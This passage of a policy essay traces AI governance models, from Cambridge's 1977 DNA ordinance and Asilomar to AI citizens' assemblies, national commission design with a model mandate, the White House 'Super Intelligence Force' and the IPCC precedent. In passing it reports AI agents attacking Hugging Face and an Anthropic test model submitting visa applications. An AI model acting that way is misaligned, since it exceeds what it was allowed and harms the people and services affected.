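### The ordinance and what became of it

The council passed the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. Vellucci had first proposed a complete ban. When that failed he voted with the rest, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, described. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) had these main terms:

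- Institutions had to train laboratory workers and submit a safety manual to the city.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a representative of the technicians and a resident with no tie to the institution.
- Institutions had to monitor workers for escaped organisms and report any unusual illness.
- Nobody could carry out experiments that needed stricter containment than a P3 laboratory with the weakened bacteria.
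- A permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every research proposal and visit the laboratories.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

Cambridge regulated molecular biology with no molecular biologists on its staff, mostly by borrowing the NIH guidelines. These were voluntary for anyone who did not take NIH money, and the city's ordinance made them compulsory for everyone in Cambridge. A city today could do something similar by refusing to buy from any AI company that had not kept the promises about outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026.

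The three-month pause lasted seven months, but it disrupted less research than it might have because Harvard's P3 laboratories were still under construction. The Harvard Crimson's *Behind the Genetics Controversy* (1978) described the disputed laboratory as not due to open until that October. MIT had some P3 laboratories ready and had to wait to use them. A council that paused an AI project already in operation would meet much stronger resistance.

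Oversight soon weakened. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that in December 1977, ten months after the ordinance passed, the new committee was still taking advice on how to monitor the research. The following year, the city passed another ordinance to create the post of health commissioner, which accidentally cancelled the DNA rules. No official noticed for two years. Vellucci suspected that someone connected with the universities had tampered with the law.

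The lapse came to light in 1980, around the time Biogen, a Swiss-based company, announced plans to make recombinant DNA products in the city. McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, reported that the council re-enacted the ordinance and recalled the review board to study manufacturing. A Biogen executive had warned that if the city did not want the company, "we will go elsewhere." Biogen came anyway, and Cambridge is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The universities deserve most of the credit, but local rules clearly did not drive the industry out.

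Berkeley and San Diego also tried to regulate the research, according to the National Library of Medicine. None of these cities had power over laboratories outside its boundary. Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who steered the Cambridge ordinance through, said that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Vellucci instead responded to the same problem by writing to Senator Edward Kennedy to ask for a congressional investigation and an end to federal funding.

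### Did Asilomar ask too little?

Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy "in private." Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha quote him in Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, where they argue that the scientists reduced the subject to the risks they knew best. The agenda covered laboratory accidents but left out ethics, biological weapons and the deliberate release of modified organisms. Nobody from the developing world attended. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the meeting's real legacy as its model of scientists governing themselves, rather than any particular rule. Shobita Parthasarathy suggests in an editorial, summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), that the celebrated precedent may have made it harder for scientists to take the concerns of the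 wider world seriously.

Berg defends the organisers on the grounds that they had only three days and an urgent question to answer. Gene therapy and modified crops were far off, whereas laboratories were waiting to start experiments that might make people ill. He adds that more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who were free to criticise what they saw. An account by a lawyer, one of the four non-scientists at the meeting, supports him on the agenda. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the lawyer recalls bringing many of the meeting's leaders back 25 years later, when they agreed that it had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately confined it to safety.

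The two sides agree that Asilomar was narrow, and even that the narrowness helped, but they disagree about what happened to the questions it postponed. Berg writes that the participants expected others to deal with those questions "as they became imminent". For modified crops, this largely did not happen. Jasanoff and her co-writers point out that the United States approved the crops with little further public discussion, and boycotts, lawsuits and a trade dispute followed. The organisers thought a recent treaty had settled the matter of biological weapons, but several states later turned out to have broken it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Meselson, a campaigner against such weapons, was absent from the meeting. A narrow question is defensible, but the convener should name the body that will take up the remaining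 questions and set a date for it to do so.

The Cambridge board did not consider wider questions either. Its mandate was public health within the city, so the residents on it judged the same laboratory hazards that the scientists had judged.

For the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, some 300 people from 25 countries returned to Asilomar, among them ethicists, artists and members of Indigenous organisations. The agenda now included biological weapons and AI. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* gives an example from the AI discussions. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had added them back and posted the altered model online. One group proposed a scale of access levels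 for biological data and models, loosely modelled on the laboratory safety levels of the 1970s.

The meeting produced 27 "entreaties" but no common statement. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10% of those attending. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the scientists' 1975 promise to restrain themselves, which the NIH could turn into rules, with the entreaties, in which signatories ask others to act without committing to anything themselves. More kinds of people attended than in 1975, but scientists still ran the process. While the meeting was under way, GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported an open statement in which civil society groups disputed the process's democratic legitimacy.

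### Assemblies on AI in Switzerland and Scotland

Recent local assemblies on AI have considered much broader questions than the Cambridge board did. The best documented met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva, according to the centre's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

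The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. A lottery weighted to match the region's population then selected 40. A familiar weakness of such lotteries is that people who volunteer differ from people who don't. Of the volunteers, 49% had a degree, against 44% of those who answered the questionnaire. The weighting reduced this share to 37.5% in the final group, but it could not correct for the absence of the 90% who never replied.

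The members spent the first weekend hearing speakers and choosing themes, and the second writing 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a task force against AI-assisted cybercrime. They also wanted more money for sports clubs and theatre, so that people would keep meeting in person.

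The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes the Scottish event as a one-day "stakeholder assembly", held on 26 March 2026 with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. It was not a citizens' assembly; the headline of Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* refers to a recommendation for one. Participants sat at 13 tables, and in each session every table wrote three policy actions on cards, which facilitators sorted on a wall. The university then drew up 16 recommendations from the results.

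Some of the participants' proposals fit local and regional powers well. New commercial data centres in Scotland would have to set up a trust to benefit nearby communities, as wind farms often do. Government would publish the water use, energy sources and carbon footprint of AI infrastructure. Public bodies would list the algorithmic tools they use and assess the effects of their data analysis. The participants also called for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

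Neither event covered catastrophic risk in depth. The Edinburgh report sets national security aside as a subject that needs separate attention. The Swiss members came closest in their preamble, where they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. None of the proposals addresses training dangerous models, AI-assisted biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

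The programme is a more likely explanation for the omission than a lack of public concern. In the Swiss questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, more than were worried about losing jobs. The speakers the EPFL AI Center names covered how AI works, what resources it needs, digital sovereignty and data security. The members then had about two days to write proposals on the whole subject, and people in that position will naturally write about what they know, such as schools and work. Cambridge's board, by contrast, had a single hazard at a known location to consider, and nearby scientists disagreed about it in public. A convener who wants residents to consider catastrophic risk will have to put a question about it in the mandate and invite witnesses who disagree.

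Both hosts also had something to gain. The Swiss proposals mention EPFL as an example of where lasting research money should go, and the University of Edinburgh recommends itself as the institutional partner of the permanent assembly. The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there is no sign that anyone steered them. But they left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with, and that shift is harder to interpret because the host was an AI research centre.

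### The case for starting locally

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would put money into assemblies like these before spending heavily on a global one. Stefaan Verhulst studies the governance of data, and Claudia Chwalisz heads DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes citizens' assemblies. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

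1. The effects of AI in schools, hospitals and transport differ from place to place, and so do people's values.
2. Residents know these circumstances and can watch a nearby authority act on their advice, which gives them reason to trust it.
3. No public authority at the global level has "teeth", so recommendations made there tend to be vague and to have little effect.
4. Therefore money for public engagement should go first to local and regional bodies, whose work can later inform global rules.

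To support premise 3, they cite a global climate assembly whose declaration consisted of seven general statements, including one that the Paris Agreement should be affirmed and enforced. They say it is hard to find any concrete effect of the process beyond the participants' experience.

Verhulst and Chwalisz's argument is convincing for the uses of AI they discuss. If a hospital wants software to help decide which patients to see first, its patients should have a say, and the hospital can act on what they tell it. But Verhulst and Chwalisz accept that AI is borderless, and their case does not carry over to a risk that crosses every border, because a town lacks the competence to act as a global authority even when no strong one exists.

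A host town's interests can be a poor guide to such a risk. Suppose that a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $16 trillion of damage, spread evenly across the world's population. The expected damage is $16 billion, and the share falling on a town of 50,000 people, about one 160,000th of the world's population, is $100,000. If the developer offers the town $1 million, residents who consider only their own interests should accept, even if they understand the risk perfectly. They might equally refuse because of the noise, and in either case the danger to everyone else would have little effect on their decision.

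Cambridge was in a better position to review genetic research than a city would be to review AI, because the people living near a laboratory would probably have been the first to catch anything that escaped from it. A dangerous AI model might not harm anyone near the machines that trained it.

Localists can reply that people in an assembly often think about more than their own interests, and that may well be true. A town that reached a considered view of the global danger could send it to its national representatives, as Vellucci did, and they could use it as evidence when they decide.

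### Signs that a local body is failing

The earliest sign is usually in the mandate. If nobody can say which official will receive the report and what power that official could use to act on it, the members will probably address their recommendations to society in general. About half of the Swiss proposals are formally addressed to society, and it is hard to see who would be at fault if nothing came of them.

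A panel on catastrophic risk should hear from at least one specialist who thinks the danger is serious and one who thinks it is exaggerated, and someone other than the host should choose these witnesses. It is a bad sign if panel members can explain how a language model works but cannot say what the specialists disagree about.

Discussion of a proposed data centre may turn to compensation before anyone has asked what the building is for, and companies have good reason to encourage this. A developer may also threaten to leave, as Biogen did. The panel should ask for evidence that the company has somewhere else to go before relaxing its conditions.

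Later failures are harder to notice. Inspections stop, vacancies go unfilled, and the committee meets mainly to discuss its own purpose. Cambridge could have caught its mistake within a year if one named official had been required to tell the council every February whether the ordinance was still in force.

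## Setting up a national commission: question, powers, members and deadline

A national government can make laws for every developer in the country and demand to see their records, neither of which Cambridge could do. A commission has only as much of that authority as its founders give it in the mandate, the written instruction that sets its question, powers and deadline and names who will receive its report.

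Drafters can learn much from completed expert commissions. Four of the five below are American. The fifth, the Warnock Committee, advised the British government on embryo research after the first births by in vitro fertilisation.

| Commission | Members | From creation to final report | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspin-Brown, on intelligence after the Cold War | 17, named by the president and congressional leaders | 17 months (1994–96) | Congress made modest changes |
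| 9/11 Commission | 10, half from each party | 20 months (2002–04) | A major law within five months |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | 10, six named by Democrats and four by Republicans | 20 months (2009–11) | Little, as Congress had already passed its main reform |
| National Security Commission on AI | 15, mostly named by leaders of congressional committees | 31 months (2018–21) | Parts of several defence laws |
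| Warnock Committee | 16, named by ministers | 24 months (1982–84) | A law six years later, and then a regulator |

### What to ask

Baird would have Congress put four questions to her commission:

1. What is the federal government's role, what ability to evaluate AI does it have or urgently need, and what emergency action can it take in the meantime?
2. What are the responsibilities of companies that develop AI and of those that deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
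3. How should information about risks pass between developers and government, among agencies, and between the United States and its allies?
4. Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

All four concern how government should organize itself to act, and they assume that it should act. Baird assumes this because industries do not normally lobby for their own regulation or warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, and she thinks the debate over whether to act should end when AI developers do both. But their doing so doesn't settle the debate. Established companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and a warning that a product might escape human control also advertises how powerful it is. The developers may well be sincere and right, but a report that assumes from the start that government should act is unlikely to persuade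 a senator who doubts them.

In six months, a commission could describe what specialists disagree about and what the downsides of each proposed measure would be if its supporters turned out to be wrong. It can't settle how likely a catastrophe is in that time.

The National Security Commission on AI shows how much a commission's assigned question can shape its report. In 2018 Congress told it to consider how the United States could keep a technological advantage in AI and meet its security needs. Its 15 members, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, produced a 756-page report that gave far more attention to losing the lead to China than to losing control of AI systems.

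The commission also attached draft legislation to its recommendations, and later commissions should do the same. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the committees that received the report could paste in the parts they liked, and they used many of them. The largest proposed changes were less successful. For example, the commission wanted the vice president to lead a new council on technological competition, but no president created it.

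### Testing Baird's precedents

Baird argues that commissions built "rapid consensus" after the Cold War and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but her examples support this less well than she suggests.

Congress created the Aspin-Brown commission in October 1994, nearly five years after the Berlin Wall fell and some months after the FBI caught Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had been spying for Moscow. It reported in March 1996. Baird, a member of the commission, credits it with proposing a turn towards threats such as terrorism years before most Americans saw the danger. The political scientist Amy Zegart later examined a dozen studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the September 11 attacks, including this one, and found that the government had fully carried out 35 of their 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies.

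The 9/11 Commission was much more successful. President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, after families of the victims had pressed a reluctant White House for an inquiry. The commissioners interviewed more than 1,200 people, held televised hearings and agreed on every recommendation. They reported in July 2004, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that December.

An AI commission would lack some of what made this possible, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no witnesses or bereaved families. The 9/11 commissioners were reconstructing an event that everyone had seen, on behalf of families who kept up the pressure, and their report came out in the middle of a presidential election. The House intelligence committee has tried to create similar urgency about AI. In a report of September 2026, it warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead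 to a similar disaster, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). The 9/11 Commission had used the same phrase about the government's blindness to al-Qaeda. It might be more effective to give the new commission a real event to investigate, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which left logs, victims and engineers who can testify.

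Baird's last example is the Markle Foundation's task force on sharing intelligence. It worked fast, but her claim that agencies soon acted on its plan is harder to confirm. In its own report, published almost two years after the task force's first, the commission called the plan an outstanding framework but observed that it "has not yet been converted into action". Some offices may have made a start, but the commissioners' account deserves more weight because they had read the agencies' files and had no stake in the plan's reputation. The plan became law only when Congress took up the commission's report.

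The private group was quick but lacked the influence of the slower official one. This is a reason to start a private working group now and let an official commission use its results later.

### Who appoints, and who sits

A president who appoints every member can fill a commission in a week, but people will see the report as the president's own. If party leaders in Congress share the appointments, finding members takes longer, but the members are harder to dismiss as serving one person or party.

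How the parties share the seats matters a great deal. The 9/11 Commission had five members from each party, so neither side could outvote the other and only a joint report was worth having. On the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Democrats had named six members and Republicans four. The six had little need to seek agreement, and they published their conclusions while all four Republicans dissented, in two separate statements. An even split might not have produced agreement either, because economists also disagreed about what caused the crisis.

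In June 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced a bill to create a National AI Commission modeled on the 9/11 Commission. It provided for 20 members, ten appointed by each party, with an interim report after six months and a final report six months later. The bill never came to a vote and expired with that Congress in January 2025. Congress evidently wanted advice on AI but preferred to get it from bodies it ran itself. While the bill was pending, the Senate majority leader held closed forums with technology executives and other invited guests, and the House set up a task force of 24 of its own members.

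Legislators who have heard the evidence and argued over a commission's report have a reason to defend it afterwards. This may be why Baird gave seats to the leaders of the committees for technology, commerce and national security. But legislators are also busy, face elections, and would be judging their own neglect. Partly for that last reason, the law behind the 9/11 Commission barred anyone holding a government job from serving on it.

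Baird would also include AI developers as members. Developers know things that nobody else does, but they can share this knowledge as witnesses, without voting on rules for their own companies.

### Getting hold of the evidence

Private companies own much of the information an AI commission needs, such as the results of internal safety tests, records of accidents and plans for the next training run. American developers share some of this with the government voluntarily. Under an executive order that Breaking Defense (2026) described in June, the government asks them for 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, and the National Security Agency defines which models qualify. The access goes to agencies and selected private partners. A commission without legal powers would have to rely on whatever those agencies or the companies chose to pass on.

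The 9/11 Commission could issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify, if its chair and vice chair agreed or six of its ten members voted for it. It subpoenaed the Federal Aviation Administration after finding that the agency had failed to hand over tapes and other records. Most other agencies cooperated without a subpoena, probably in part because they knew the commission could issue one.

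Britain's experience shows that a national commission may be unable to compel evidence from foreign AI developers. In 2018 a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation repeatedly asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, to give evidence. He declined, and the committee could do nothing while he stayed out of the country. It obtained a set of Facebook's internal papers only because an American entrepreneur who had them was visiting London, where a parliamentary officer went to his hotel to demand them. A full statutory inquiry has stronger powers within Britain. In 2023 the High Court upheld the Covid-19 inquiry's demand for a former prime minister's unedited WhatsApp messages, which the government had gone to court to withhold. But neither a committee nor a statutory inquiry can compel a company in California to give evidence, so a British commission would do better to ask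 the government to make cooperation a condition of its contracts with AI companies.

A commission's founding terms should cover how it handles secret material. The White House allowed only a four-person team from the 9/11 Commission to examine the president's daily intelligence briefings, after months of negotiation. An AI commission would also need to see commercial secrets, and test results that someone might use to learn how to make a weapon. Its members need security clearances, and it needs the power to publish one version of its report and keep a fuller one for those allowed to read it. Material may be labelled secret just because it is embarrassing, so someone independent of both the companies and the agencies should decide what to leave out of the public version.

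A commission can also meet in private out of habit. The National Security Commission on AI held its early meetings in private, and a privacy group sued. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the open-meetings law for advisory committees applied to the commission, which then met in public.

### Deadline, money and the duty to reply

Congress has already tried a six-month deadline for an AI commission. The law creating the National Security Commission on AI, signed in August 2018, required an initial report within 180 days, by February 2019, but the members did not meet until March.

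Baird wants the new Congress to be ready to act on AI by spring 2027. If Congress created her commission by law in December 2026 and the members again took seven months to assemble, they would first meet in July 2027 and deliver their six-month report in January 2028. The obvious remedy is to set a deadline for the appointing leaders and let the commission begin once most seats are filled.

A commission can be pointless if it reports too late. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its explanation of the crisis in January 2011, six months after President Obama signed the main reform of American banking law. But the findings of an AI commission that reports once and closes will soon be out of date, even if it reports on time. An early report, a final one and an update a year later would suit the subject better.

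A commission's initial budget should be large enough for it to finish its work, because if it runs short it has to ask the people it is investigating for more money. Congress first gave the 9/11 Commission $3 million and eventually raised this to $15 million. An AI commission that wants to run its own tests on models will need specialists and computing power as well as lawyers and historians.

American commissions usually have no right to a government reply. After the 9/11 Commission closed, its members raised private money to monitor the government's response, and in December 2005 they published a report card with five Fs and twelve Ds. In Britain, departments are expected to answer a Commons committee's report within two months. Ministers can still reject the recommendations, but they have to do so publicly and give a reason.

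The US Congress used a stronger mechanism to close military bases in the 1990s. It knew that every member would fight for the base at home, so it had a commission draw up a single list. Once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days, which Congress never did. The same procedure would give unelected commissioners too much power over AI, where the choices involve values as well as savings. A guaranteed vote on the commission's draft bill would be a reasonable compromise.

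### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". It has four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its other members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump did not initially say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

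The force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting. That started a 120-day clock, which runs out on 12 February 2027. By then it has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, in three areas:

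- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability", the heading that comes closest to loss of control

Neither report had appeared by early December.

In addition to the force's study, Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the accord that AI executives signed in September, and Michael will build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other failures. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes the force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrections. According to the White House, the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

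The force is better described as an executive-branch committee for coordinating policy than as a public commission. It promises to consult widely, as a commission would, but it answers to the president. Outsiders know about its first meeting only from an announcement the White House gave first to one news outlet and an account it gave to another. The force's leaders, unlike a commission's members, also hold enforcement powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency, for instance, can take AI companies to court.

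That explains most of its secrecy. The open-meetings law exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, though the exemption would be doubtful if Sacks sits as a private citizen. The law does apply to the science advisers' council, because most of its members come from outside government. The council's risk study is therefore the part of the exercise most like a commission's work. However, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) gives the council's purpose as strengthening American leadership in science and technology, which is not the same as looking for risks.

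The task force went from announcement to charter in 11 days, faster than any body that needs an act of Congress could, and its members can act on their findings without persuading anyone else. But they are judging their own government's policy, and the answer is partly given in advance. The task force is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Baird's questions tend towards the opposite answer, and a sceptic could fairly complain that either body had already made up its mind.

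Critics have focused on the accord the task force is meant to carry out. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets AI companies define the scope of their own oversight. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is more hopeful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects the companies to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets standards for its own members, as brokers have in American finance. But he doubts that anyone would trust six companies to decide what "safe" means, so he would add members from hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could publish their objections or take them to an official overseer.

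The force also affects any later commission, which would probably turn to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre for technical help. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that continues, a commission that wants independent tests will have to pay for them elsewhere, perhaps at a national laboratory. The Justice Department has meanwhile started a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to keep "bad actors" from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

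### A regulator, a private host or a lottery

Sunstein would create a regulator instead of a commission. It would have the power to investigate from its first day and might have to publish a report on risks within 90 days, along with a classified version. AI companies might have to fund it, much as nuclear operators pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs through fees.

The case for going straight to a regulator is that Congress can state a goal and let the agency fill in the rules as the technology changes. Two developments in American law weaken this case. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a vague law is likely to lead to years of litigation. Sunstein also acknowledges that the Court has almost eliminated independent agencies, apart from the Federal Reserve. A president could probably dismiss the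 new regulator's members at will. Sunstein suggests that the president might publicly promise not to, but nobody could enforce the promise.

A commission can also prepare the way for a regulator. In 1984 the Warnock Committee recommended a licensing authority for embryo research and a limit of 14 days on growing embryos in the laboratory. Its report was influential even though it included dissents from members who disagreed with parts of it. Parliament did not legislate until 1990, but Britain's medical research council and the obstetricians' college set up an interim voluntary licensing body in 1985. Six years would be far too long for AI, but it makes sense to establish what the rules should be, apply them voluntarily and then make them binding.

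Founders who can't get a law passed may look for a private host. Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* needs nobody's permission and is scheduled early enough to influence candidates' platforms before the next presidential election. It seeks money from foundations, companies and individuals. That is acceptable for a study of jobs, but a body investigating whether AI companies are safe would not be believed if it took their donations. A private host also cannot compel anyone to testify.

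Private bodies can at least continue after a public commission closes. When the National Security Commission on AI closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to carry on its work. In December 2026 the project published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a task force on the future of work that it ran with the chipmaker Nvidia. The successor to a commission appointed by Congress has therefore worked with a company whose chips most AI developers buy.

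*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, to select three constitutions for AI models, of the kind Anthropic wrote for Claude. Members would first spend three months learning about AI. Candidate constitutions could come from developers, research groups or petitions with 100,000 signatures. A company could decline to use any of the three selected, but it could not then sell to the federal government under contracts that required one of them.

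Frazier's plan would be enforced through purchasing, so it needs no new regulator. Its reach is narrower than it first appears, because a constitution governs what a model does when its training has worked, and loss of control is largely the fear that training will fail. The council would also depend heavily on the Commerce Department's testing centre to vet its teaching materials, analyse the submissions and propose amendments, so whoever directed the centre could influence the council indirectly.

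### How national commissions fail

Some commissions fail because nobody fills the seats. The 9/11 Commission recommended a board to protect civil liberties, and Congress made that board independent in 2007. It had no members from early 2008 until 2012.

Other commissions break down over internal disputes. In 1991 four members of a Canadian royal commission on reproductive technologies sued, complaining that they had too little say over its research and management. The government dismissed them. The remaining commissioners reported in 1993, but Parliament didn't pass a law until 2004. The founders could have avoided at least the lawsuit by writing down who controlled the staff and who could see the drafts.

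Agreement can also weaken a report. The 9/11 commissioners stayed unanimous partly by declining to blame individual officials. Members of an AI commission will be tempted to recommend "further research" and "appropriate safeguards", which they can all sign because neither commits anyone to anything. A split report that states two clear positions would be more useful to a legislature.

The most common failure is probably that the government thanks the members and does nothing. As with a local panel, the warning sign is a mandate that doesn't say who must reply.

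### A model mandate

This draft is for a country with two main parties. Elsewhere the numbers in clauses 2 and 3 would need to change.

1. The commission shall report on the serious harms that advanced AI could cause, what specialists disagree about, what developers and agencies should do, what powers and staff the government lacks, and which international agreements are most urgent. It shall begin by establishing the facts of one recent incident, which the legislature will name.
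2. The leaders of the two main parties shall each appoint six members within 30 days. No member may hold public office or have a financial interest in an AI developer. Each party's appointees shall choose a co-chair. Work begins when each side has filled four seats.
3. The co-chairs together, or any seven members, may compel documents and testimony, including developers' test results and incident records.
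4. The government shall decide on security clearances for members and senior staff within 45 days.
5. Hearings and papers are public, except for details that would help someone cause serious harm or that the law protects as secret. A retired judge shall settle disputes over what to withhold.
6. The co-chairs shall jointly appoint the director. Every member may see all research and drafts.
7. The commission shall report six months after its first meeting, again after twelve, and once more a year later. Members may publish dissents.
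8. The legislature shall provide the whole budget in advance. The commission may not accept private money.
9. The head of government shall answer each recommendation publicly within 60 days, with reasons. The legislature shall vote on the commission's draft bill within 120 days.
10. The final report shall list the questions the commission could not settle, including how much risk the public should accept, and name a body to take up each one. A named official shall report every year for five years on what the government has done.

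Seven votes out of twelve means that a subpoena always needs someone from the other side.

Founders will rarely get all ten clauses. The guaranteed vote is the most likely to be dropped, since legislatures dislike binding their own timetable, and a commission can work without it. The power to compel evidence is worth a long fight, because without it the commissioners will mostly summarise what the companies have already published.

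## International scientific panels and the climate precedent

Officials in Brazil or India have no particular reason to accept an American national commission's account of how dangerous a model is, especially if American AI companies supplied most of the evidence. An international scientific panel tries to give all governments the same account of what researchers know, and leaves each government to decide how to respond.

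Most proposals for an international scientific panel on AI start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988.

### How the climate panel works

The IPCC assesses only published research and does none of its own. Its members are nearly 200 governments, which elect a bureau of scientists to run the work. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to limit it. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors. Each working group's own bureau then selects them, and Hicks and Ward note that it can add experts it knows through their publications.

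The IPCC (2024) describes a long series of drafts and reviews:

1. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
2. The authors write a second draft, along with a Summary for Policymakers, the short part that most officials will read. Experts and governments review both at the same time.
3. The authors revise again, and governments send written comments on the summary.
4. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They accept the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, without editing it.

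IPCC authors reply in writing to reviewers' comments on the drafts. At the final meeting, every government present has to agree to every line, but the authors can veto any wording they consider inaccurate, according to Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?*. Delegates can therefore make a true sentence vaguer or remove it, but they can't add one that the authors consider false.

A full cycle takes about six and a half years. The current one began in July 2023 and should end with an overall report in 2029.

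### What approval buys, and what it costs

Governments that approve a summary explicitly acknowledge the science in it, as Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* points out. Their negotiators then can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists. The first assessment, in 1990, gave countries a common account of the science to work from before they signed the UN climate treaty two years later.

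A government can approve a scientific summary and later change its position. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. At the UN climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

Approval also affects what the summary contains. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income, which some feared would count against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the longer report, which few ministers were likely to read.

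Scientists can be overcautious even without pressure from governments. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel did not think anyone could model it well enough. The summary mentioned the omission, but the range still looked like an upper and lower limit. An AI panel could easily make the same mistake. If it reports only what its members can agree on, it will tend to leave out the outcomes they understand least, including the catastrophes that led people to ask for a panel.

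Line-by-line approval also seems to suit some subjects better than others. *Politics of approval* reports that the first IPCC assessments of impacts and responses were more troubled than the one on physical science, partly because the people working on them had no shared conventions for the work. AI is probably closer to the troubled cases. Yoshua Bengio has similarly said that climate scientists agree with one another more than AI researchers do (Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance*).

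By March 2026, governments had failed at five consecutive meetings to agree even on a timetable for the IPCC's next three working-group reports. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Carbon Brief that the latest meeting had been "frustrating and disappointing". Some governments want the reports finished in time for an official review of climate progress in 2028. Others argue that hurrying would make the science less robust, a position Third World Network sets out. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* quotes a delegation's complaint that governments do not normally negotiate the timeline at all.

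### From a proposal to a UN panel

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early plan for a climate-style panel on AI. Its eleven authors, including Bengio, worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They were not the first to suggest such a panel, but they worked out what it would do and why it might fail. Despite its name, their Commission on Frontier AI would be a scientific panel, in which experts from many countries assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and try to reach a common position.

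Their main argument for it is that some AI risks may need international action before anyone has been harmed, and governments are unlikely to act that early while experts disagree about where the technology is going.

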